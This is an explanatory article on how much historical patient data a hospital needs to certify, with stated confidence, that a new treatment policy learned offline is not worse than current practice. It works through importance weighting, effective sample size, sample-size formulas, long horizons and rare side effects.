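# How much historical data is needed to change a treatment policy safely

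## Policies, patient records and what it means to certify a change

Safe policy improvement is a problem in statistics and machine learning. The task is to use records of past decisions and their outcomes to find a new way of deciding, and to show with a stated confidence that it is not appreciably worse than the current one. The problem belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn to make sequences of decisions from the results of earlier ones. It falls in the offline branch, where the system has a fixed set of records and cannot try anything out. Medicine is an obvious application because hospitals hold large files of past treatment and nobody wants a computer to learn by experimenting on patients. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that did much to define the problem, gives the example of a sometimes fatal disease for which doctors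 already have a treatment and an analysis of old cases suggests another. Thomas would call the new treatment safe to adopt only if the analysis guarantees, with high confidence, that it is at least as good as the old one.

In an invented example, clinicians give a drug to 5% of eligible patients, and 20% of all eligible patients, treated or not, die within 30 days. The hospital has records for 10,000 eligible patients, so 500 received the drug, 9,500 did not, and 2,000 died. Based on these records, a learning system proposes giving the drug to 10%, 50% or all of eligible patients. Before acting on the proposal, the hospital wants to know whether more patients would die.

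A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each treatment for each patient state. The *state* is the information the rule uses at the moment of decision, such as age, blood pressure and kidney function. Clinicians' unwritten habits amount to a policy, and they are the existing policy here because they produced the records. This policy must be described with probabilities because clinicians often treat similar patients differently. Without that variation, the records could not be used to compare patients who got the drug with similar patients who did not.

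One patient's recorded sequence of states, treatments and outcomes is a *trajectory*, and the number of successive decisions in it is the *horizon*. The drug example has a horizon of one because the clinician decides only once. Horizons in intensive care can be much longer. Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, studied 78 children on ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. The children's trajectories last 80 hours on average, and every hour the staff could raise, lower or leave alone each of four controls.

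The *policy value* is the average outcome that would result if clinicians followed the policy. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the existing policy in the drug example has a value of 0.80. Somebody has to choose which outcome to measure, and the choice is usually less simple than survival or death. In the ECMO study, the value combines hourly movements of vital signs towards target ranges with penalties for neurological injury. The reported gain of 1.28 over a policy that imitates clinicians is in points on that scale and cannot be converted into children saved. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026), a review of the field, warns that a policy rewarded for short hospital stays may discharge people too early.

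The hospital can work out the value of its existing policy by counting survivors, but it can't do this for the proposed policy because no group of patients has ever been under it. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates a proposed policy's value from data produced under the existing one. One approach gives each recorded patient an importance weight, which is larger the more the proposed policy favours the treatment that patient received. Another fits a model of future outcomes under the proposed policy. Both need *coverage*, meaning that clinicians sometimes gave each treatment the proposed policy would use to patients similar to those who would receive it. If no clinician in the example ever gave the drug to a patient with kidney failure, the file holds no outcomes that show how treating everyone would affect such patients, and a file ten times as long from the same clinicians would hold none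 either. A proposal to treat 10% could leave those patients out.

### The guarantee

Apart from the names of the policies, the formal statement is nearly the one that Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, use:

$$\Pr\big(V(\text{proposed}) \ge V(\text{existing}) - \zeta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

V(existing) is 30-day survival under present practice, 0.80. V(proposed) is the unknown survival that the hospital would see if it switched. The tolerated loss ζ (zeta) is how much worse the proposed policy may be and still count as safe. If the hospital sets ζ at 0.01, it accepts up to ten additional deaths per 1,000 eligible patients. The hospital must choose this value itself, because it can't be determined statistically. The error rate δ (delta) is the highest accepted probability of approving a policy that is worse than allowed.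 With δ at 0.05, the whole line means that, with probability at least 95%, survival under the policy the hospital ends up with is at least 79%.

The "Pr" describes the procedure over many possible files of records, because neither of the two values is random. Survival under the proposed policy is a fixed but unknown number. Another 10,000 patients from the same hospital, however, would have produced a slightly different file, and perhaps a different proposal. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who computes 0.8 as a 95% lower bound on a new policy's performance. The researcher may report exactly that, but it would be wrong to report that the performance is at least 0.8 with probability 0.95, since once the records are in, the performance either is at least 0.8 or is not.

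*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) uses a different probability. It takes the records as given and considers how likely the proposed policy is to meet the standard across the possible environments that could have produced them. This Bayesian reading allows a hospital to say that, given its records, the policy has a 95% chance of meeting the standard, which Thomas rules out. But it requires a prior assumption about which environments are plausible. A hospital that receives a "95% guarantee" should find out which of the two probabilities it refers to.

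A procedure may also propose no change, in which case present practice continues and nothing gets worse. Thomas points out that a procedure would still satisfy a 5% error rate if, whatever the records contain, it proposed no change 95 times in 100 and a very bad policy the other five times. So δ is not the chance that an approved policy is bad, and it also matters how often the procedure approves anything.

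A policy can pass this test without being shown to improve survival. If an analysis estimates survival under the 10% policy at 0.81, with a 95% lower bound of 0.793, the policy passes because the bound is above the floor of 0.79. But the analysis has not ruled out a true survival of 0.793, which would mean seven more deaths per 1,000 patients than now. To show a benefit, the lower bound would have to exceed the current survival of 0.80. Clinical trials make the same distinction between non-inferiority and superiority. A policy with a higher estimate of 0.84 but a lower bound of 0.77 would fail both tests. Setting ζ to zero would require survival to be no worse than now, and a negative ζ would require an improvement.

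Which certificate the hospital needs depends on why it wants to change its policy. Giving a drug to more people costs money and causes side effects, so a certificate that mortality will rise by no more than one point is a weak reason to do it. If the proposal were to give an expensive drug less often, the same certificate might be enough to justify the change.

### An average, under the old conditions

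Policy value is an average over all eligible patients, and a little arithmetic shows how much an average can hide. Suppose, unrealistically, that clinicians hand out the drug by lottery and that the proposed policy would do the same with a larger share q of patients. Write m₁ for mortality with the drug and m₀ for mortality without it. Overall mortality is then qm₁ + (1 − q)m₀, and moving from 5% to q changes it by

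$$(q - 0.05)(m_1 - m_0)$$

With a tolerated loss of one percentage point, the drug itself may be this harmful before the policy breaches the limit:

| Share of eligible patients given the drug | Newly treated patients per 1,000 | Largest rise in mortality from the drug that stays within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 20 points |
| 50% | 450 | 2.2 points |
| All | 950 | 1.1 points |

The small change is easy to certify because it would pass even if the drug were very harmful, so the hospital needs to know little about the drug's effect. At the limit in the first row, mortality would be 19% without the drug and 39% with it, and treating 10% of patients would raise overall mortality from 20% to 21%. All ten additional deaths per 1,000 would be among the 50 newly treated patients, so the change would kill one in five of them. A hospital would presumably notice a 39% death rate among its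 500 treated patients. It would be less likely to notice the same harm in a group of thirty. Zhao lists hidden harm to smaller groups as one reason to test more than a policy's average outcome. A hospital that cares about a particular group has to certify the change for that group, using that group's records.

Some harms should be ruled out entirely rather than reduced on average. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) distinguishes safe policy improvement, which guarantees performance relative to an existing policy that it assumes to be safe, from a "shield", which limits the available actions to those that are provably safe under a model of the dangers. The two can be used together. In the drug example, a shield might forbid giving the drug to patients with a known allergy, however good the average result looked. Zhao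 similarly argues that developers should not represent hard clinical exclusions only as large penalties, because an optimiser can offset a penalty with gains elsewhere.

The other large omission is change over time and place, since the guarantee holds only for the conditions under which the hospital collected its data. Thomas acknowledges that his own methods depend on this. If bacteria became resistant to a treatment after the records were made, an analysis of those records will overestimate how well the treatment now works. Zhao adds that a policy validated in one hospital may fail in another with different staffing or documentation. More records from the original conditions would not solve either problem, because they reduce uncertainty only about those conditions. Any use of historical data assumes that the future resembles the past to some extent, so the practical question is whether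 anything relevant has changed since the records began.

### Where the problem came from

Methods that guarantee improvement existed before 2015. In 2002, Kakade and Langford published conservative policy iteration, which guarantees with high confidence that each successive policy improves on the last. Thomas found that, on a toy problem of moving across a small grid, it needed more data to make one policy change than his own methods needed to come close to the best policy. He concedes that the comparison is unfair because Kakade and Langford had not meant their method for practical use. Another family of algorithms guarantees a policy close to the best possible one. Thomas cites a case in which this required about 10¹⁷ time steps on a similar grid, against roughly 10³ for a certified improvement by his methods. Much of that gap arises because it is far easier to show that a policy beats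 the present one than to show that it is close to the best possible.

The thesis builds on two 2015 papers by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh. Earlier off-policy estimates came without any measure of their accuracy. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* supplied a lower confidence bound on the value of a policy that nobody had yet used. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* then used such bounds to search for better policies. The user chooses a minimum performance level and an error rate, and the algorithm returns either a policy or "no solution found".

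None of the tests involved patients. They used the grid, a standard exercise with a simulated car, and a digital marketing task. In one marketing example in the thesis, the existing policy had a click rate of 0.00432, and 100,000 trajectories gave a 95% lower bound of 0.00447 for the proposed policy. That is a proven benefit in the sense above, and the new policy's true rate was later estimated by simulation at about 0.00496. Certifying a difference of that size took a great many trajectories, though clicks are rare, unlike deaths in the drug example.

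Later work builds the caution into the policy itself. Laroche and colleagues count how often each treatment occurs in each state. Where the count falls below a threshold, the new policy keeps the existing policy's probability for that treatment, and it can improve only on the rest. This requires knowing the existing policy, which nobody in medicine knows exactly. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) covers the case where that policy must also be estimated from data. In the ECMO study, a recent clinical use of the idea, Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues grouped similar hours of care, estimated the clinicians' policy from the frequencies in each group, and tried thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 records. They estimated the resulting policy's value from the same kind of historical data and did not try it on any child.

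Whether a hospital can certify a change depends on the size and kind of change and on what staff recorded, as well as on the number of records. The hospital's 10,000 records might be ample for a proposal to treat 10% of patients but nearly useless for a proposal to treat everyone, because the second relies almost entirely on the 500 patients who got the drug and so has a much smaller effective sample size. The records also provide less evidence about extending the drug to patients who almost never received it than about doubling its use among patients who often did. If clinicians gave the drug only to patients who looked strong enough to tolerate it, and nobody recorded who looked strong, the treated patients would tend to survive more often regardless of the drug's effect. Another 100,000 records of that kind would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

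## How many patients a change of a given size requires

A hospital can estimate how many records a proposal needs before analysing any of them. For a single decision, this takes a few lines of algebra. The algebra is simplest if we again assume, unrealistically, that clinicians in the drug example give the drug at random, so that every eligible patient has a known 5% chance of getting it. Uneven clinical habits would generally increase the number of records needed, though a good model of which patients are likely to die could reduce it somewhat.

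### Importance weights and effective sample size

A patient's importance weight is the probability of the treatment they received under the proposed policy, divided by its probability under the existing one. Under a proposal to treat 10%, a patient who got the drug has a weight of 0.10/0.05 = 2, and a patient who didn't has a weight of 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. In the hospital's file of 10,000, the 500 treated patients then count as 1,000 and the 9,500 untreated patients count as 9,000, which is the mix the hospital would have if it treated 10%. The weighted average of the outcomes estimates survival under the proposed policy:

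$$\hat V(\text{proposed}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i$$

Here wᵢ is the weight of patient i, and rᵢ is 1 if that patient survived and 0 otherwise. If the file has coverage and there is no confounding, the estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many possible files equals the true value.

Reweighting costs precision because the result depends more on some patients than on others. Under a proposal to treat everyone, each treated patient has a weight of 20 and each untreated patient has a weight of zero, so 9,500 of the 10,000 records drop out of the estimate. The usual measure of this loss is an effective sample size named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

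$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

If every weight is 1, the formula gives n²/n = n, and nothing is lost. With 500 weights of 20 and the rest zero, it gives 10,000² / (500 × 400) = 500. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, derive it as an approximation to n divided by 1 + Var(w). Because importance weights average 1, that is the same as n divided by the mean squared weight. For a lottery that now treats a share p and would treat a share q, with Δ = q − p for the rise in use, the mean squared weight is

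$$\frac{q^2}{p} + \frac{(1-q)^2}{1-p} = 1 + \Delta^2\left(\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p}\right)$$

For the hospital's three proposals this gives:

| Proposed use of the drug | Weight of a treated patient | Weight of an untreated patient | Mean squared weight | Effective sample from 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0.947 | 1.053 | 9,500 (95%) |
| 50% | 10 | 0.526 | 5.263 | 1,900 (19%) |
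| All | 20 | 0 | 20 | 500 (5%) |

Kish's formula is easy to compute, but it's also easy to trust too much. *balance* (2023), a paper on software for correcting biased samples, notes that the formula assumes no correlation between weights and outcomes. In the drug example, that assumption fails if the drug affects survival, because treated and untreated patients have different weights. Elvira and colleagues doubt that the formula is even a reasonable approximation. Its result always lies between 1 and n, so it can't show when an estimate has infinite variance. It also ignores the outcome, although the same weights can work well for one outcome and very badly for another.

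The effective sample size can also fail to reveal a gap in coverage. Suppose 1,000 of the hospital's 10,000 patients have kidney failure and none of them got the drug, so all 500 doses went to the other 9,000. Under a proposal to treat everyone, the 500 treated patients now have weights of 18 and everyone else has a weight of zero. The effective sample size is still exactly 500, even though the file has no information about the drug's effect on a tenth of the patients. The hospital should also check the average weight, which falls from 1 to 0.9.

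### Estimating the difference between two policies

An effective sample of 9,500 means that the hospital can estimate survival under the 10% policy almost as precisely as survival under present practice. But the guarantee concerns the difference between the two, and the hospital can estimate that far more precisely than either value. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, make this point about recommender systems, where a company deciding whether to release a new version wants to know how much better it is than the current one. When both estimates come from the same records, they share much of their chance error, and the shared part cancels in the subtraction. When the existing policy produced the records, the estimator of the difference is

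$$\hat D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w_i - 1)(r_i - \beta)$$

where β is a constant that centres the outcomes. Since w − 1 averages zero, the choice of β doesn't change what the formula estimates, but it does change the noise. Jeunen and Ustimenko derive the best value. For the lottery it works out at 95% of the survival rate among treated patients plus 5% of the rate among untreated ones, and it equals 0.80 if the drug does nothing. Centring matters a good deal here. The mean square of an outcome coded as 1 for survival is 0.80, whereas the mean square of the centred outcome is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. A hospital that forgot to subtract β would need five times as many patients for the same precision.

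To get the variance, note that w − 1 equals Δ/0.05 for a treated patient and −Δ/0.95 for an untreated one. If the outcome variance σ² is the same in both groups, squaring these values and averaging them over the 5% and the 95% gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat D) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[0.05\left(\frac{\Delta}{0.05}\right)^2 + 0.95\left(\frac{\Delta}{0.95}\right)^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2\Delta^2}{n}\left(\frac{1}{0.05} + \frac{1}{0.95}\right)$$

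The last bracket is 21.05, and 20 of that comes from the treated patients. Changing the policy changes survival by Δ times the drug's effect, so the standard error of the change in survival is Δ times the standard error of the drug's effect. With 10,000 records, the standard error of the drug's effect on survival is √(0.16 × 21.05 / 10,000), or 1.84 percentage points. The standard error of the change in survival is therefore 0.09 points for the move to 10%, 0.83 for the move to 50% and 1.74 for treating everyone.

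The hospital gains more from estimating the difference directly when the two policies are similar. With centred outcomes, the variance of the proposed policy's value is σ²/n multiplied by the mean squared weight. For the variance of the difference, the multiplier is lower by 1. The multipliers for the 10% policy are 1.053 and 0.053, so the variance of the difference is about a twentieth as large. For treating everyone they are 20 and 19, so there is almost nothing to gain. In simulations with between 800 and 1.6 million records, Jeunen and Ustimenko also found that the direct comparison gave narrower intervals and detected real differences more often. None of their data came from medicine, but the advantage follows from algebra that doesn't depend on what the outcome is.

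### The number of patients

The hospital wants to avoid approving a policy that is worse than it allows, and it also wants a reasonable chance of approving one that is acceptable. The error rate δ covers the first aim. The second is *power*, the probability that an acceptable policy passes, and trials often set it at 80%. Under a normal approximation, a one-sided error rate of 5% requires the estimate to lie 1.645 standard errors above the floor. To have an 80% chance of that, the true value must lie a further 0.842 standard errors up. If the drug has no effect, the distance from the true difference of zero to the floor is the tolerated loss ζ, which must therefore equal 2.486 standard errors. Solving for n gives

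$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 0.16 \times 21.05 \times \Delta^2}{\zeta^2} = \frac{20.83\,\Delta^2}{\zeta^2}$$

With ζ = 0.01 this is about 208,000 × Δ², which gives the first column of patient numbers below. If the drug lowers mortality by two percentage points, the true difference is 0.02Δ and the distance to the floor grows to ζ + 0.02Δ, so fewer patients are needed. To prove benefit, the hospital has to exclude a difference of zero, and the distance to zero is only 0.02Δ.

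| Proposed use | Rise in use, Δ | Patients needed to exclude a one-point loss if the drug does nothing | The same, if the drug cuts mortality by two points | Patients needed to prove a benefit if the drug cuts mortality by two points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 520 | 430 | 52,000 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 42,000 | 11,700 | 52,000 |
| All | 0.95 | 188,000 | 22,300 | 52,000 |

If the drug does nothing, certifying a policy of treating everyone takes 361 times as many patients as certifying one of treating 10%. The effective sample sizes differ only by a factor of 19, so a hospital that compared those alone would badly underestimate how much easier the small change is to certify. The 10% policy needs few patients because it could absorb a 20-point harm, as the earlier table showed, and a harm that large takes few patients to rule out. The figure of 520 patients is only a rough guide, because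 about 26 of them would have received the drug and about five of those 26 would have died, and a normal approximation isn't very reliable with five deaths.

The hospital has 10,000 records. If the drug does nothing, that is enough for an 80% chance of certifying any rise in use up to about 27% of patients. The proposal to treat half would have about a 33% chance of passing, and the proposal to treat everyone about a 14% chance. Since the proposal to treat everyone would probably fail even if it were harmless, its failure would not be evidence against the drug.

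The last column is the same in every row. A smaller change reduces the benefit and the noise in the same proportion, so Δ² cancels and n = 20.83/0.02², or about 52,000. (Allowing for the slightly smaller outcome variance when fewer treated patients die brings this to about 48,000.) A small change can therefore be very easy to certify as nearly harmless, but proving it useful takes as many patients as it would for a large change. With 10,000 records, the chance of proving this two-point benefit is about 29%, whatever the size of the change. Raising that chance would take more patients, a more effective drug, or records from a place where clinicians used the drug more evenly.

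That last option can help a lot, because the bracket 1/p + 1/(1 − p) depends on past practice. It is 21.05 when clinicians treat 5% of patients and only 4 when they treat half. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how to choose the policy that will generate the data, and notes that this choice has a dramatic effect on bias and variance in any finite sample. With records from a hospital that had assigned treatment by coin toss, certifying the same 95-point rise would take about 35,700 patients instead of 188,000. Equivalently, 5,000 records from that hospital contain as much information about the drug as 26,000 from the 5% hospital. The extra precision does not help establish whether the hospital's patients and staff are similar enough for the answer to carry over.

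The number of patients required is less sensitive to the error rate δ than to the tolerated loss ζ. Reducing δ from 5% to 1% raises the number by 62%, and reducing it from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the number by 2.5. Halving ζ multiplies it by four. All these figures rely on the normal approximation, and confidence bounds that avoid it need more data, sometimes much more.

### The same average change, spread out or concentrated

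So far the size of a change has been one number, Δ, because the lottery treats everybody alike. Most proposals from learning systems instead pick out particular patients and change their treatment completely. Suppose a system proposes giving the drug to every patient with a certain complication, and these patients make up 5.3% of those eligible. Clinicians now treat 5% of them, like everyone else, and the proposal doesn't change treatment for the other 94.7% of eligible patients. Overall use rises by 0.053 × 0.95, or about five percentage points, the same increase as when the hospital doubles everybody's chance from 5% to 10%.

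The data requirement is very different. The variance depends on the average of the squared change across patients, and squaring penalises concentration:

$$\text{spread out: } 0.05^2 = 0.0025 \qquad\qquad \text{concentrated: } 0.053 \times 0.95^2 = 0.0475$$

Ruling out a one-point loss in overall survival takes about 520 patients when the change affects everyone and about 9,900 when it affects one patient in 19. The effective sample size also falls, from 95% of the file to 50%. Both cases require about 26 treated and 495 untreated patients from the population whose treatment will change. The second case takes 19 times as many records because only one in 19 comes from that population.

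A system usually concentrates a change on one group because it expects the drug to work better there, and a larger effect takes less data to prove. But because the data requirement falls with the square of the effect, the drug must work √19, or about 4.4, times as well in the chosen group before a benefit from the concentrated policy is as easy to prove as one from the spread-out policy. If the average effect is a two-point fall in mortality, the group would need a fall of nearly nine points.

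The change requires even more patients if it targets those whom clinicians rarely treated. If clinicians gave the drug to 1% of the patients with the complication, and the proposal again raised overall use by five points by treating all of them, the requirement would be about 49,000 patients, 95 times the figure for the spread-out change. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a patient's contribution to the variance of a standard estimator is bounded above and below by constants divided by the probability that the existing policy would have given that patient the proposed treatment. As that probability approaches zero, the number of patients required grows without limit, and at zero there is no coverage.

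High variance also affects which policy a system proposes. In an example with 1,000 individuals, Liu and colleagues compare a policy that is well represented in the data with a worse one that is poorly represented. The learning algorithm picks the worse policy 36.5% of the time because its noisy estimate sometimes comes out higher by chance. A system that searches through thousands of possible rules has many more chances to make this mistake, so the rules with the best estimates will tend to include some with little evidence behind them. Liu and colleagues reduce the noise by using a model's prediction wherever a weight would be too large. This helps on average, but the estimates for the most unusual recommendations then come almost entirely from the model rather than from patient data.

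Designers can also keep a new policy close to existing practice from the start. In *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot*, Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues (2019) describe an automated help system at Microsoft. To learn about alternatives, the system can choose at random among 20 possible responses 10% of the time, so each response other than its default comes up about once in 200 times. They calculate that a new policy which agrees with the old one half the time, and otherwise chooses at random, would then have an effective sample of 1% of the records. Penalising new policies for departing from the old one raised the effective sample size as much as fivefold, with little effect on the average result. The case for giving up some possible improvement to get a more reliable estimate is presumably stronger in a hospital than in customer support.

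### Repeated decisions

Many treatments involve a series of decisions, such as how much fluid to give every four hours. The probability of a series of decisions is the product of the probabilities at each step, so a patient's importance weight is the product of the weights at each decision, and small changes in policy compound. If clinicians make 20 decisions about a patient and the proposed policy raises the chance of giving the drug from 5% to 10% at each of them, a patient who never received it has a weight of 0.947²⁰, or 0.34. A patient who received it three times has a weight of 2³ × 0.947¹⁷, or 3.2.

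If each decision multiplies the mean squared weight by the same factor, regardless of what came before, the share of the sample that remains after H decisions is 1 divided by that factor to the power H. The factor is 1.0526 for a rise from 5% to 10% and 5.263 for a rise from 5% to 50%.

| Decisions per patient | Effective sample if each chance rises from 5% to 10% | Effective sample if each chance rises from 5% to 50% |
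|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 19% |
| 5 | 77% | 0.025% |
| 20 | 36% | practically none |
| 80 | 1.7% | practically none |

0.025% of 10,000 trajectories is two and a half patients. Even the slight change becomes a problem over a long stay. In the ECMO study, which had 78 children and roughly 80 hourly decisions for each, a change this slight to just one control would leave an effective sample of about 1.3 children. Estimating the difference between policies directly also helps less over a long stay, because the policies grow less alike with every decision. If the treatments make no difference to survival, ruling out a one-point loss takes 520 patients for a single decision and about 17,700 for twenty.

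The exponential growth also occurs outside the drug example. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) proves this with a simple construction. At each of H steps there are two possible actions. The existing policy picks one at random, and the proposed policy always picks the first. The reward is 1 if the first action is taken at every step, and 0 otherwise. A recorded trajectory matches the proposed policy with probability 1/2ᴴ, and each matching trajectory has a weight of 2ᴴ. With n recorded trajectories, the variance of the estimate is therefore (2ᴴ − 1)/n. With 20 decisions, about one trajectory in a million matches.

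A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which keeps the estimate within the range of possible outcomes. Guo and colleagues show that this version can also need on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories, and that its errors can be harder to notice. In their construction, the estimate is 0 until the data include a matching trajectory, and exactly 1 after that. With 20 decisions and 10,000 trajectories, there is a 99% chance that no trajectory matches. Ten research groups, each with its own dataset of this size, would probably all report 0 when the true value is 1, and their agreement would make the estimate look precise.

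In medicine, the problem is most severe for policies that name a single treatment in every state, because any patient whose clinicians departed from the recommendation even once gets a weight of zero. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, note that the number of patients with non-zero weights then falls exponentially with the number of treatment decisions. In their sepsis data, only 25 of 3,855 test patients had non-zero weights. They also found that these patients had unusually short stays, since fewer decisions give clinicians fewer chances to depart from the policy. The remaining sample is therefore unlike the patients to whom the policy would apply. As one remedy, they suggest evaluating policies that allow several treatments in a given state, each with some probability, and leave the final choice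 to a clinician.

#### Whether a better method could avoid the problem

Importance weighting is only one way of estimating a policy's value, so it is natural to suspect that the exponential cost belongs to the method. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, show that for unbiased estimates without further assumptions it does not. Their own "doubly robust" method uses a model to predict each patient's outcome and uses importance weights only to correct the model's errors, which usually removes much of the noise. They then prove that no unbiased estimator, theirs included, can have a variance per trajectory below

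$$\sum_{k=0}^{H} \text{E}\big[W_k^2\,U_k\big]$$

E is the average over patients treated under the existing policy, and Wₖ is the product of a patient's weights for the first k decisions, with W₀ = 1. Uₖ measures how unpredictably the patient's expected outcome under the proposed policy changes when new information arrives after decision k, for example when blood pressure collapses after a dose. The last term, at k = H, covers the final outcome. The bound multiplies each surprise in a patient's course by the square of the weight accumulated so far. Even a perfect predictive model can't remove this contribution, because the illness itself is unpredictable.

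For the single decision in the drug example, with patients who are all alike at the start, the bound is 0.16 times the mean squared weight. Reweighting centred outcomes achieves this bound, so a more complex method could gain little. For five decisions that each raise the chance of the drug from 5% to 50%, the mean squared weight is about 4,040. If survival is as uncertain after the fifth decision as it was at the start, an unbiased estimate with a standard error of one percentage point needs at least 6.5 million patients.

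Jiang and Li derive the bound for the case in which the state is the patient's whole recorded history, so information about one patient carries over to another only if their histories up to that point are identical. Most applied work instead makes the Markov assumption, that a short summary of the patient's present condition is enough to predict what happens next. Patients who reached the same condition by different routes can then be pooled, which makes estimation easier. Methods that fit a model of future outcomes depend on some such pooling to avoid needing exponentially more data. Jiang and Li caution that every assumption made during evaluation makes the result less credible, and that the bias it introduces is generally hard to measure from the data. A hospital with long trajectories therefore has to choose between an estimate that avoids the assumption but is too imprecise to use and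 one that pools patients and is more precise. Theடsecond estimate is reliable only if the summary is good enough, which the hospital cannot judge from the number of records it has.

Doubly robust estimates also involve this choice. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) points out that the accuracy of these estimates still depends on the effective sample size, and that they have a further bias when the probabilities of the clinicians' treatments must be estimated from the records, as is usually the case.

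#### Changing fewer decisions

The relevant horizon is the number of decisions a proposal changes, which may be much smaller than the number a patient goes through. Where the proposed and existing policies give the same probabilities, the weight is 1 and the step adds no variance to the weights. Guo and colleagues prove that if the changes affect at most K steps of a trajectory, the worst-case variance grows as 2ᴷ instead of 2ᴴ. A proposal to change only the first dose of an antibiotic has a horizon of one, even if the patient then spends three weeks in hospital and clinicians make hundreds of further decisions as usual. Similarly, when policies choose among fixed courses of treatment that each last J steps, the exponent falls from H to H/J. A hospital might therefore be able to certify a choice between two standard three-day protocols with far too little data to certify a new rule for every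 hour of those three days.

When treatment involves repeated decisions, comparing two policies can also require estimating how often patients reach the states where the policies differ. *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) shows that estimating the differences between policies, without estimating how any one policy behaves, is enough for single decisions but not for repeated ones. In its counterexample, two policies act identically at first and differ only in two rare states. One policy does better in the first of these states and the other does better in the second. Which policy is better overall depends on how often each state occurs, and this can't be learned from what happens inside the two states. For example, a rule that handles bleeding better and clotting worse may be an improvement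 in a ward where bleeding is common and a mistake in one where it is rare.

Narang and colleagues also show that it is almost enough to learn how one reference policy behaves and then how every other policy differs from it. In their setting, the learner chooses what data to collect, so their sample sizes don't carry over to a fixed set of records. But the hospital starts with something close to what they require, because its records show how often patients under the existing policy reach each state.

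### Harms too rare to appear in the records

The calculations above concern mortality, which is common in the drug example. They give little protection against a severe side effect that affects one patient in a thousand. For harms this rare, the relevant records often contain no events, and a standard error computed from zero events is zero, which is plainly wrong.

A simple rule covers this case. If a drug causes a harm in a proportion h of patients, the chance of seeing no case among n treated patients is (1 − h)ⁿ. The largest h that is still compatible with the records at a 5% error rate is the one that makes this chance equal to 0.05. For small h, (1 − h)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿʰ, so

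$$e^{-nh} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If there are no cases among n patients, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n at a 5% error rate and 4.6/n at a 1% error rate. If there is one case, the limit at a 5% error rate is about 4.7/n.

Here n is the number of patients who received the drug. The hospital has 10,000 records but only 500 treated patients, so if none of them suffered liver failure, a true rate of 3/500, or six per thousand, remains possible. At that rate, the 10% policy could cause three cases among the 500 newly treated patients in every 10,000. Giving everyone the drug could cause 57 cases among the 9,500 newly treated patients, so the same data are much less reassuring about the larger change. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the hospital would need 30,000 treated patients with no cases, which would require records of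 600,000 eligible patients if 5% received the drug.

The evidence is weakest for changes concentrated in a small group of patients. In the earlier example, 5.3% of patients had the complication, and only about 26 of those in the hospital's file received the drug. If none of the 26 had liver failure, the true rate in that group could still be about 11%, and the proposal is to treat every patient with the complication. Evidence from the other 474 treated patients helps only if the complication doesn't make liver failure more likely, which is a medical judgement. The rule also assumes that staff would have recorded the harm if it had happened. If the hospital's file stops at 30 days, it will contain no cases of a side effect that takes three months to develop, however many patients it covers.

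## Computing a lower bound and deciding whether the change passes

To judge a proposed policy, the hospital computes a lower bound, a number that survival under the policy is unlikely to fall below, and compares it with the floor of 0.79. The two 2015 papers by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh set out a procedure for this, and much of the later work changes one part of it.

Thomas and colleagues split the records, putting a fifth in a training set and the rest in a test set. An algorithm uses the training set to choose one candidate policy. The hospital then computes a lower bound on the candidate's value from the test set alone. If the bound reaches the floor, the procedure returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found" and clinicians keep the current policy. In the drug example, the test set would hold 8,000 patients, about 400 of whom received the drug. The gap between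 the estimate and the lower bound would be about 12% larger than if the bound were computed from all 10,000 records.

The algorithm uses the training set to predict the lower bound each policy will get on the test set, then picks the policy with the best estimated value among those predicted to pass. A search for the best estimate alone might well propose treating everyone, which probably can't pass the test with 8,000 records even if the drug is harmless. With few records, the search also tends to overfit, finding a policy that looks excellent in the training set and then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues reduce this problem by considering only mixtures of the existing policy and a new one. If the new policy makes up a fifth of the mixture, a patient who now has a 5% chance of getting the drug could have a chance between 4% and 24%.

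The estimate helps the hospital interpret a failed test. If the estimate is 0.80 and the lower bound is 0.77, more records might settle whether the policy is acceptable. If the estimate is 0.75, more records would probably confirm that the policy is worse than allowed.

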